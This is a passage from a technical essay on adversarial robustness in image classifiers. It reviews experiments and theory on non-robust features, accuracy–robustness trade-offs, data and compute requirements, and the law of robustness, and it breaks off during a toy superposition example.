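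| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on blurred and noisy images but lowered it by 17 points in fog. Yin and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training pushing a network towards low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes mainly affect. The explanation has limits, because training on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%.

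A robust feature may therefore still fail in fog. AutoAugment uses no adversarial loss, yet in the table it improved ordinary accuracy and did better than adversarial training on average across the corruptions. So better training for accuracy seems able to remove part of the fragility to everyday changes. The table includes no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of adversarial perturbations.

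### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever the training method. They compared learning from labels with three methods that don't use them: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion. The test had four steps:

1. Build a non-robust dataset from a standard network trained with labels, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their control dataset. Let each starting image change by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.
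2. Build a robust dataset in the same way from an adversarially trained network, with no limit on the change.
3. Train a new network on one of these datasets by each method, then fit a linear classifier to its representation, using the labels of the same dataset.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary test images, and divide it by the accuracy the same method reaches when it learns from the original photographs.

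They call the ratio in step 4 relative usefulness, and judge each kind of feature by its worst ratio over the four methods.

| Relative usefulness | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst method | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst method | 0.672 | 0.134 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The paper also lists 0.074 for contrastive learning with non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet. That is below the supposed minimum of 0.134, so one of the two figures must be wrong, but both are far below 0.672.

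Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone stamps on training images so that a network associates it with a label. The comparison is apt in that a backdoor is useful only for classification. But a backdoor predicts the label only because someone planted it, whereas nobody planted anything in the ordinary test photographs that networks trained on D_det classified with accuracy well above chance.

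The low ratios are also hard to interpret, because images in the non-robust dataset don't look like their labels. If an image labelled "ship" looks like a frog, a network that learns without labels will mostly learn to represent the frog. The linear classifier must then predict "ship" from faint features that the network's representation may not have preserved.

A network that learns by restoring missing pixels has little reason to learn a faint pattern. Its loss is typically the squared error, to which a pattern with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 contributes at most 0.25. If pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image typically vary by about 0.25, the whole image contributes 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. On this rough estimate, the pattern accounts for about 0.13% of the total, so the network can ignore it with almost no increase in loss, even if the pattern separates ships from frogs perfectly. Contrastive learning may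 also miss the pattern, because it trains a network to ignore whatever random cropping and recolouring change, and a faint pattern may not survive them.

The non-robust features are still of some use to these methods. In another of the paper's tests, a contrastive network classified 78.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that is the right baseline, contrastive learning's ratio of 0.433 with non-robust features means an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

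### Does this refute the specification reading?

Fragile features help a network that learns from labels, but not one that learns by filling in missing patches. This counts against the view that they are general knowledge about objects that people happen to lack. It doesn't count against the claim that the standard objective rewards them, because we would expect this difference if the objective decides which patterns a network picks up.

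The main test is also biased, because all the non-robust features came from networks trained with labels. Unsurprisingly, they suited training with labels best. In an appendix, Li and colleagues instead took the perturbations from the other three kinds of network, starting from random noise rather than photographs.

| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy of a new network trained with labels | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
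|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Every method did best with perturbations from its own kind of network, although the contrastive network learned almost as much from the masked-image perturbations as the masked-image network did. The 60.0% result means that the problem isn't limited to training with labels, because contrastive learning has hidden features of its own, which another contrastive network can learn from pictures that look like noise to a person.

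Attacks followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples made for one network trained with labels usually fooled others trained with labels, even if their architecture was different. They transferred poorly to networks trained in another way, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more for transfer than the architecture does. This counts against explanations based on architecture alone. Since all the networks learned from the same photographs, it also weakens the idea that networks share weaknesses simply because they share training data.

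The separation is less sharp than it first appears, because some of the poor transfer was due to details of the attack. When the researchers attacked the full contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they simplified the attack to only push the network's representation of an image away from the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

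People disagree about whether fragile features are real partly because they assume that a pattern is either signal or noise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is and how bright it is, even though there was no flare in the scene.

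Buckner gives the example of visual migraines he had during a stay in Germany, which occurred only when he cycled through a particular forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shimmer in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

Artefacts can be predictive, so test accuracy cannot distinguish them from genuine properties. Here Buckner draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that emeralds will be green after that date and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they are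 used to it.

Two features that agree on every image from D and disagree only on altered images pose the same puzzle, because no test set drawn from D can provide evidence for one over the other.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. People notice certain similarities because doing so helped their ancestors survive, which is some reason to trust those similarities. But as Buckner points out, this gives no reason to think that the similarities people miss are false. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them would misunderstand the birds' mating displays. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on comparable patterns.

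Whether a pattern that people can't perceive is knowledge or an artefact can depend on how it is used. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a sudden jump, their sum always overshoots near the jump. In a published version of the argument, Buckner notes that this overshoot could help someone time a heartbeat, but could cause a serious mistake if the same person used it to read the heart's voltage for a pacemaker.

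Buckner is a little quick to equate "non-robust" with "inscrutable to humans". The definition that Ilyas and colleagues use doesn't mention people, and people can perceive the patterns to some extent. Buckner himself cites a study by Elsayed and colleagues in which perturbed images fooled people who saw them only briefly, and one by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed a network's labels for adversarial images at rates well above chance.

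### How to tell an artefact from a real pattern

Buckner proposes a method from sociology called triangulation, in which researchers study the same question with several different methods and put more trust in patterns that recur. The results of Li and colleagues are not a clear failure of triangulation, because the methods must address the same question, and filling in missing patches is a different task from identifying what a picture shows. Networks of different architectures that all learn from D_det are closer to what Buckner proposes, and the patterns did recur across them. But those networks have much in common, and Buckner warns that triangulation only works if researchers know which design choices to vary.

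His other test is intervention. Treating a migraine changes nothing in the forest, which shows the shimmer was never part of it. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be real. The test is hard to apply to photographs, since editing a picture never changes the animal. The intervention would have to change the scene itself, for example by dyeing the fur and taking a new picture.

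The question of fault depends partly on where an artefact comes from. Using an artefact of the data, such as the grain from the hospital scanner, lowers the loss on D, so a perfect learner would use it. Other artefacts come from the network's own processing. Early image-generating networks, for example, left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures, which researchers traced to the spacing of one operation and reduced by changing it. A better-designed learner might not need such patterns, and any vulnerability they caused would be a competence deficit.

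### Medical images

Medicine is a good place to ask whether hidden patterns are worth having, because a label such as "pneumonia" refers to the patient's condition and not to what the picture looks like. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied five small datasets, which include tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each they trained three networks of the same design:

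- one on the original images, in the standard way;
- one on perturbed images with random labels, built like D_rand, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255;
- one by adversarial training at the same budget.

The networks trained on perturbed images did far better than guessing on all five. Their balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute this accuracy to non-robust features alone, which goes too far because random labels allow the leakage that Goh found in D_rand. Choosing the labels by a fixed rule would have been the stricter test.

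They then tested the networks on damaged copies of the test images, with added noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and so on.

| Balanced accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The retinal task has four classes, so the standard network was hardly better than guessing on damaged scans. Adversarial training gave the best results on damaged images in four of the five datasets. The exception was chest X-rays, where even the network trained only on perturbed images held up well. Evidently, some features that an attacker can easily reverse survive ordinary damage.

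The better network for a clinic depends on how often its images are damaged. By the figures above, adversarial training is better for tissue slides if more than about 37% of the images are damaged, and for retinal scans if more than about 24% are.

It is less certain that fragile features caused the standard networks to fail. Adversarial training changes much else about a network, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on more varied images might have narrowed the gap, as AutoAugment did on CIFAR-10. They also note that the damage was artificial, the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and all the networks were convolutional. The comparison most relevant to the scanner problem, using images from a different hospital, has yet to be done.

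### When hidden features mislead

A feature that predicts the label on average will sometimes indicate the wrong label, even in an unaltered image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 photographs used to test ImageNet models. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

| Number of photographs | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
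|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

They call the 2,140 photographs "jammed", because they believe that fragile features misled the standard network on them. Three experiments support this:

- **Filtering.** When they removed fine detail, the standard network got 31.8% of the jammed photographs right. It had got none of them right before, by definition.
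- **Cropping.** When they trimmed 2% from the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 photographs left the jammed group and 873 others joined it.
- **Grafting.** They moved the fine detail of a jammed photograph onto one that both networks classified correctly. The new picture took on the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues infer that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the rest of the picture. They describe this fragility as a property of the model and the data together, because removing it from one photograph lets it appear in another.

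Ordinary disagreement between networks could explain much of this. Any two networks disagree about some photographs, mostly ones that neither classifies with much confidence. If photographs are selected because one network got them wrong, its accuracy on them starts at zero and can only rise when they are changed slightly. Cropping will also move photographs near a decision boundary across it in both directions, so the number of photographs in the group stays about the same. The paper can't rule this out because it doesn't report how often two standard networks disagree, or how filtering and cropping affect their disagreements.

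The grafting result is weak evidence for a similar reason. Both networks had classified the receiving photographs correctly, so those photographs probably contained plenty of evidence for the right answer, and the grafted detail was added only at its natural strength.

Even if fragile features caused every disagreement, they would have helped the standard network 5,002 times and hurt it 2,140 times, as useful but imperfect features do. "Jamming" on this scale is compatible with the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, although it means that fragile features do not always help on unaltered images.

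The more telling result is how little the networks' failures overlapped. To compare two architectures, Zhang and colleagues divided the number of photographs in both jammed groups by the number in either. The result was usually below 0.15. Two random groups of this size would score about 0.02, so the overlap was greater than chance but still small. If the photographs contained misleading patterns that any network would pick up, the groups should have overlapped far more. Which photographs mislead a network therefore seems to depend largely on the network.

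### Wrong by whose standard?

In an article in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas describes the reliance on such features as "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". This description leaves open which of the two has the better features. Someone could call a predictive feature wrong by several standards, and where the fault lies depends on the standard.

The network did what its training rewarded, and nothing is wrong with it if the standard is accuracy on D. Someone who wants only accurate labels for more images from the same source has no reason to complain.

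If we judge a model by how it performs in other conditions, the fault lies in the choice of data. No learner can discover from two hospitals' scans that a third hospital's scanner leaves no grain. Scans from twenty hospitals might reveal it, without a change to the loss formula. This is still a failure of specification, because D is part of the objective, but collecting more varied data is a familiar remedy.

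Human perception is the most common standard for judging these features, but it is better justified for some tasks than for others. What people see in a CIFAR-10 picture determines whether it counts as a "cat", so a network that disagrees with them is wrong. The fault is in the training objective, which doesn't require the network's labels to match human perception on altered images, and more examples from D would not add that requirement. Whether a patient has pneumonia, however, doesn't depend on what a radiologist sees in the X-ray. If a hidden texture predicts pneumonia better than the radiologist can, the radiologist is missing something.

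Yet a network that relies on the texture is still wrong about a perturbed X-ray, because changing the pixels does not change the patient's condition. The texture is good evidence only when it comes from the lungs rather than from an attacker. Standard training never penalises a network for failing to distinguish these two cases, so a network can rely on a genuine feature and still be open to attack.

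## Would a perfect learner trained only for accuracy still be vulnerable?

Standard training allows a network to rely on fragile features, but whether a perfect learner would do so depends on the data. Nobody knows the exact distribution behind a set of photographs, so theorists study artificial tasks whose distribution they choose. They can then derive the most accurate possible rule and check mathematically whether it is vulnerable to attack. In some tasks that rule is fragile, in others it is robust, and in others a fragile rule and a robust one both achieve the highest possible accuracy.

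### One strong clue and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1.

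Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. That puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the average matches the label's sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03·y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't reverse x₁, because its two possible values are 2 apart.

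The most accurate rule adds up all the evidence. In log-odds, x₁ contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, while the weak features together contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.

| Rule | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

A perfect learner would use the rule in the last row, because that rule makes the fewest errors on D. More data or a larger network would only bring a learner closer to it, so the standard objective conflicts with robustness in this task.

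Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other rule avoids the conflict. If p is the reliability of x₁ and a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 99.9% accurate can be at most 1.9% accurate under attack.

The proof uses the fact that a shift of 2η gives the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other. Let a be the rate at which the classifier contradicts the weak features when x₁ agrees with them, and let b be the rate when x₁ disagrees.

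- **Without an attack**, the weak features point to the true class, so answering against them is an error. They agree with x₁ with probability p. The error rate is p·a + (1 − p)·b, which is at most δ.
- **Under attack**, the weak features point to the wrong class, so the classifier is right only when it answers against them. They now disagree with x₁ with probability p. The robust accuracy is (1 − p)·a + p·b.

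Multiplying the error rate by p/(1 − p) gives p²/(1 − p)·a + p·b. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the robust accuracy, which proves the bound. The bound is tight because the rule that uses only x₁ has an error rate of 5% and a robust accuracy of 95%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force because, after the attack, someone who knew the distribution but not about the attacker would typically favor the wrong class by about three million to one, even when x₁ pointed to the right one. The example therefore assumes that the correct label stays the same even though the attack reverses almost all the evidence for it. That assumption is reasonable if x₁ represents what people see and the label describes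 the same thing, as CIFAR-10 labels do.

Real data can behave similarly, at least with simple models. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only a few of the most correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. As they added less correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

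### When the attacker measures distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues studied a related task in which the images of each class follow a normal distribution. The two classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much images vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. If the directions vary independently, the resulting classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance.

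This gives a measure of distance based on the data, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in each direction in standard deviations of the data in that direction. The coarse and faint patterns from before have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, so a change of 0.5 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the coarse pattern and a whole one for the faint pattern. Both changes have the same ℓ2 norm, so the faint pattern is the better target for an attacker limited by that norm.

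Ilyas and colleagues proved that this mismatch determines how much an attack can raise the loss. In their theorem the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty, set by a constant C, for the size of the change. If sᵢ is the variance in direction i, the formula for the increase comes to

Σᵢ [ (C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

With C = 4 and two directions that both have variance 1, the increase is about 1.56. If the variances are instead 1.5 and 0.5, the total is the same but the increase is 3.44, nearly all of it from the direction with less variation. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when images vary equally in every direction, because the two measures of distance then agree.

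Robust training leaves the estimated means unchanged but inflates the estimated variances. For a direction with true variance s, the learner's estimate becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ is close to zero for a tiny attack budget and larger for a bigger one. The table takes 1/λ = 1 for illustration, and gives the two patterns means that are equally large relative to their standard deviations.

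| | Coarse pattern | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| True variance | 25 | 0.25 |
| Weight after standard training | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Estimated variance after robust training | 27.0 | 1.64 |
| Weight after robust training | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The robust learner treats the faint pattern as much noisier than it is, so the faint pattern's weight falls from ten times the coarse pattern's weight to less than twice. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior, an assumption that comes from the person who chose the norm rather than from the data.

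Unlimited data would not help the standard learner here either, since it would only estimate the true variances more exactly. But the theorem's formula for the rise in loss does not contain μ, so the rise doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are. The loss can therefore rise a lot without changing any predicted label.

### Too few examples

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, we need to explain why learners fail to find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons for vulnerability: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

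Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make the case for a shortage of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They also used two normal distributions, with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Both have standard deviation σ in every direction, where σ is at most a small constant times d^¼. One training example is then enough for 99% accuracy, but the number needed for robustness with an ℓ∞ budget of ε grows roughly as ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half.

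To see where the difference comes from, suppose there are a million features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 for a given class and a noise level of 15. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as its weights.

- With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a new input the true signals still add up to a score of 1,000,000, while the noise contributes only about 230,000 in either direction, so the answer is almost always right.
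- An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift every feature against its weight, and the noisy weights are large. This lowers the score by about 3,000,000 and reverses the answer.
- With 25 examples, much of the noise in the weights has averaged out. The same attack lowers the score by about 630,000, and the answer stays right.

This learner never trains on a perturbed input. With unlimited examples, its weights would approach θ, which gives the most accurate rule, and the attack would lower the score by only 250,000. The vulnerability is therefore a lack of competence, because more data removes it without a change in the objective. Tsipras and colleagues reach the opposite result with a very similar distribution because their attacker can move each weak feature by twice its mean, while the attacker here can move each feature by only a quarter of its mean.

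Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage with real images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, standard accuracy levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. These results are evidence that learners trained for robustness need more data, but not that more data would make a learner trained only for accuracy robust.

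### Rules that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) considered learners whose rules are too simple to be robust, no matter how much data they have. In his first example, each of n features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

With 100,000 features, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. The attacker can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier fails on at least a constant share of inputs under this attack, and that among linear rules that add up some of the features, the more accurate ones are more fragile. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and loses no accuracy.

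The trade-off therefore exists only among the simple rules. On unaltered inputs, every feature is already +1 or −1, so rounding changes nothing. The two rules give the same answer on every input D can produce, so they score equally on the standard objective.

Schmidt and colleagues studied a similar task and found that rounding also removes the need for extra data. The number of examples a linear classifier needs to be robust grows almost in proportion to the input dimension d, while a classifier that rounds its inputs can be robust after a single example. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, adding a layer that rounds each pixel gave almost the best robustness then known at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. A better-designed learner can therefore be robust under the standard objective, at least on a dataset where rounding loses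 so little information.

Nakkiran's second example is harder to fix. Let z be a random string of n bits and g a function that gives each string the label 0 or 1, chosen so that no fast program can predict g(z) noticeably better than guessing. The input consists of z and one extra number, ε·g(z). Reading the extra number always gives the right label, but an attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase that number. A robust rule has to compute g from z, which takes time exponential in n.

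### Too little computation

Nakkiran's example concerns how long it takes to run a robust classifier, while Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn studied how long it takes to find one. In their task, inputs from both classes look like random noise except in a few hidden directions. Along those directions, each class clusters around its own regularly spaced values, which alternate with those of the other class. Someone who knows the directions can separate the classes even after a sizeable perturbation. The researchers then added one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other.

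A linear classifier can quickly learn to use the added coordinate, but any attacker with a budget above ρ can erase it. The number of examples needed to identify the robust rule grows only in proportion to the dimension d, but computing the rule from those examples can be hard. Bubeck and colleagues proved that learners that use only approximate averages over the data, a class that includes gradient descent, need a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of d. This holds even if the learner knows each average with exponential precision.

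The result depends on that restriction to averages, which Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced with a standard cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. They built a task whose robust classifier can tolerate perturbations about as large as the inputs.

They also give evidence against the idea that robustness takes an impractical amount of data. If some classifier in a finite collection is robust, the number of examples needed to find a nearly equally robust one grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. For 2^d candidates, that number is proportional to d.

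It is unclear whether photographs are hard in this sense, which Bubeck and colleagues call the most important open question for their thesis. Human vision is some evidence that photographs are not, because people recognise objects robustly with a limited brain. However, evolution may have done part of the search.

Even if classifying photographs robustly were computationally hard, this would not make standard learners incompetent at their own objective. In both constructions the fragile clue always gives the right label, so even with unlimited computation, a standard learner could not lower its loss by finding the hidden pattern. Limited computation explains why robustness might remain difficult after someone has changed the objective.

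### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower limit on the size of a robust model. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in the input. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits,

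L ≥ √(n·d/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples at all, but keeping L at a moderate constant takes about n·d. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, which are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. A high-dimensional normal distribution is an example, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
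- The labels contain some noise.

The argument is short when the labels are random and the model fits them all exactly. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't take both +1 and −1 often. The probability that it matches a random label with the value it takes less often is at most about exp(−d/L²), and the probability that it matches all n labels is about exp(−n·d/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least n·d/L². Rearranging gives the law, L ≥ √(n·d/p).

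Bubeck and Sellke compared this with robust training on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Because handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, they estimated n·d at one to ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion.

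They call these comparisons highly speculative. The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They cite an estimate that ImageNet varies in only about 40 dimensions. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later removed the second assumption. Peter (2026) explains in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that one bound without this assumption is of order √(n/p). This bound has no factor of d, so it no longer proves that robustness takes d times as many parameters. Peter also describes a version for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues (2026), which limits the average distance from an input to the decision boundary to about p/(n√d). By that measure, a comfortable distance takes at least n√d parameters instead of n·d.

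The law also gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed fragile at every size, while another became robust once it had about n·d parameters.

The law would not apply to a perfect learner, because it covers only models that fit noise in a finite sample, like the network that memorised wrongly labelled black and white squares. As Bubeck and Sellke point out, it also would not apply to a learner that stopped before it fitted the noise. The law is therefore about a lack of competence, and it leaves open whether a model that had fitted no noise would be robust.

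### Are the classes in real photographs far enough apart?

The distance between classes partly determines whether photographs resemble the task of Tsipras and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Training-set distance as a multiple of the budget |
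|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In every case, the distance between classes is at least three times the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues proved that if every possible image in one class is at least 2r from every possible image in any other, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, which remains the correct one because an image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

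They conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict in image classification because current training methods generalise poorly, not because the conflict is inherent. They also reply directly to Tsipras and colleagues, in whose example the classes overlap because a normal distribution has no outer limit.

The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion, because the theorem concerns every image that D can produce and the table covers only the images in the datasets. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the distributions overlap. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the task with 10,000 weak features, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attack budget of 0.06. By the test in the table, these classes would look better separated than those of any real dataset there, even though no accurate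 classifier for them is robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not guarantee a perfect classifier for the distribution. They argue that images close to another class must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. But test examples from the artificial task would be just as far from the training examples of the other class. The table does rule out one simple explanation of vulnerability, that the datasets contain many nearly identical images with different labels.

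### If an accurate and robust classifier exists

Human vision is a better reason to expect that such a classifier exists for photographs. People decide what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, and a perturbation within the budget doesn't change their judgement, so a classifier that copied their judgement perfectly would be robust. Nakkiran makes this argument, as do Bubeck and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

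If a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier existed, the standard objective could not penalise robustness. The specification claim would survive only in a weaker form, that the objective permits fragile models. This is true but explains little, because an average over D permits any behaviour, robust or fragile, on images that D never produces. The cause of trained networks' fragility would then have to be in the learner, for example a bias toward simple rules. A learner with different biases could be robust under the same objective, as the network that rounded its pixels was.

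However, two classifiers can make equally few errors and still have different losses, so the training loss can favour a fragile classifier even when accuracy does not. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but any standard loss leads to an accurate and fragile one. The maximum-likelihood learner shows how this can happen. Suppose the positive class has a coarse value of 1.5 or 2.5 and a faint value of 0.09 or 0.11, the negative class has the same values with a minus sign, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. A classifier that uses only the coarse value is correct on every input, attacked or not. But the learner weights each value by its mean over its variance, which is 2/0.25 = 8 for the coarse value and 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 for the faint one. The resulting classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can fool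 it on all of them.

The tie in accuracy also has to be exact. Suppose that in the task of Tsipras and colleagues x₁ were right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%. A rule that uses only x₁ would then be 99.9% accurate with or without an attack, which most people would call both accurate and robust. The best combination of all the features would be 99.995% accurate on unaltered inputs and 3.2% accurate under attack. A perfect learner trained only for accuracy would choose that combination, losing almost all its robustness to get about one more input in a thousand right. Such a learner would also use fragile features in photographs if they settled even a few of the cases that robust features leave in doubt.

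## Does vulnerability come from how networks store features?

One explanation of adversarial examples is that networks store too many features in layers of fixed width, a limit that a perfect learner could avoid by using as large a network as it needed. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. Its features overlap, so changing one also alters how strongly others seem to be present. This side effect is called interference, and an attacker may be able to exploit it.

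*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" in a slightly different sense, to mean a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Smaller networks may represent it as a direction that involves many neurons. A feature in this sense doesn't have to predict the label.

### Three features in two dimensions

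Suppose a layer with two units stores three features of a photograph: whiskers, wheels and leaves. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the network spaces three arrows of length 1 evenly, 120 degrees apart. It multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it projects the total onto that feature's arrow. The overlap between any two arrows is −0.5, so

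reading for whiskers = whiskers − 0.5 × wheels − 0.5 × leaves

The other two readings work the same way.

| Strength of whiskers, wheels, leaves | Reading for whiskers | Reading for wheels | Reading for leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

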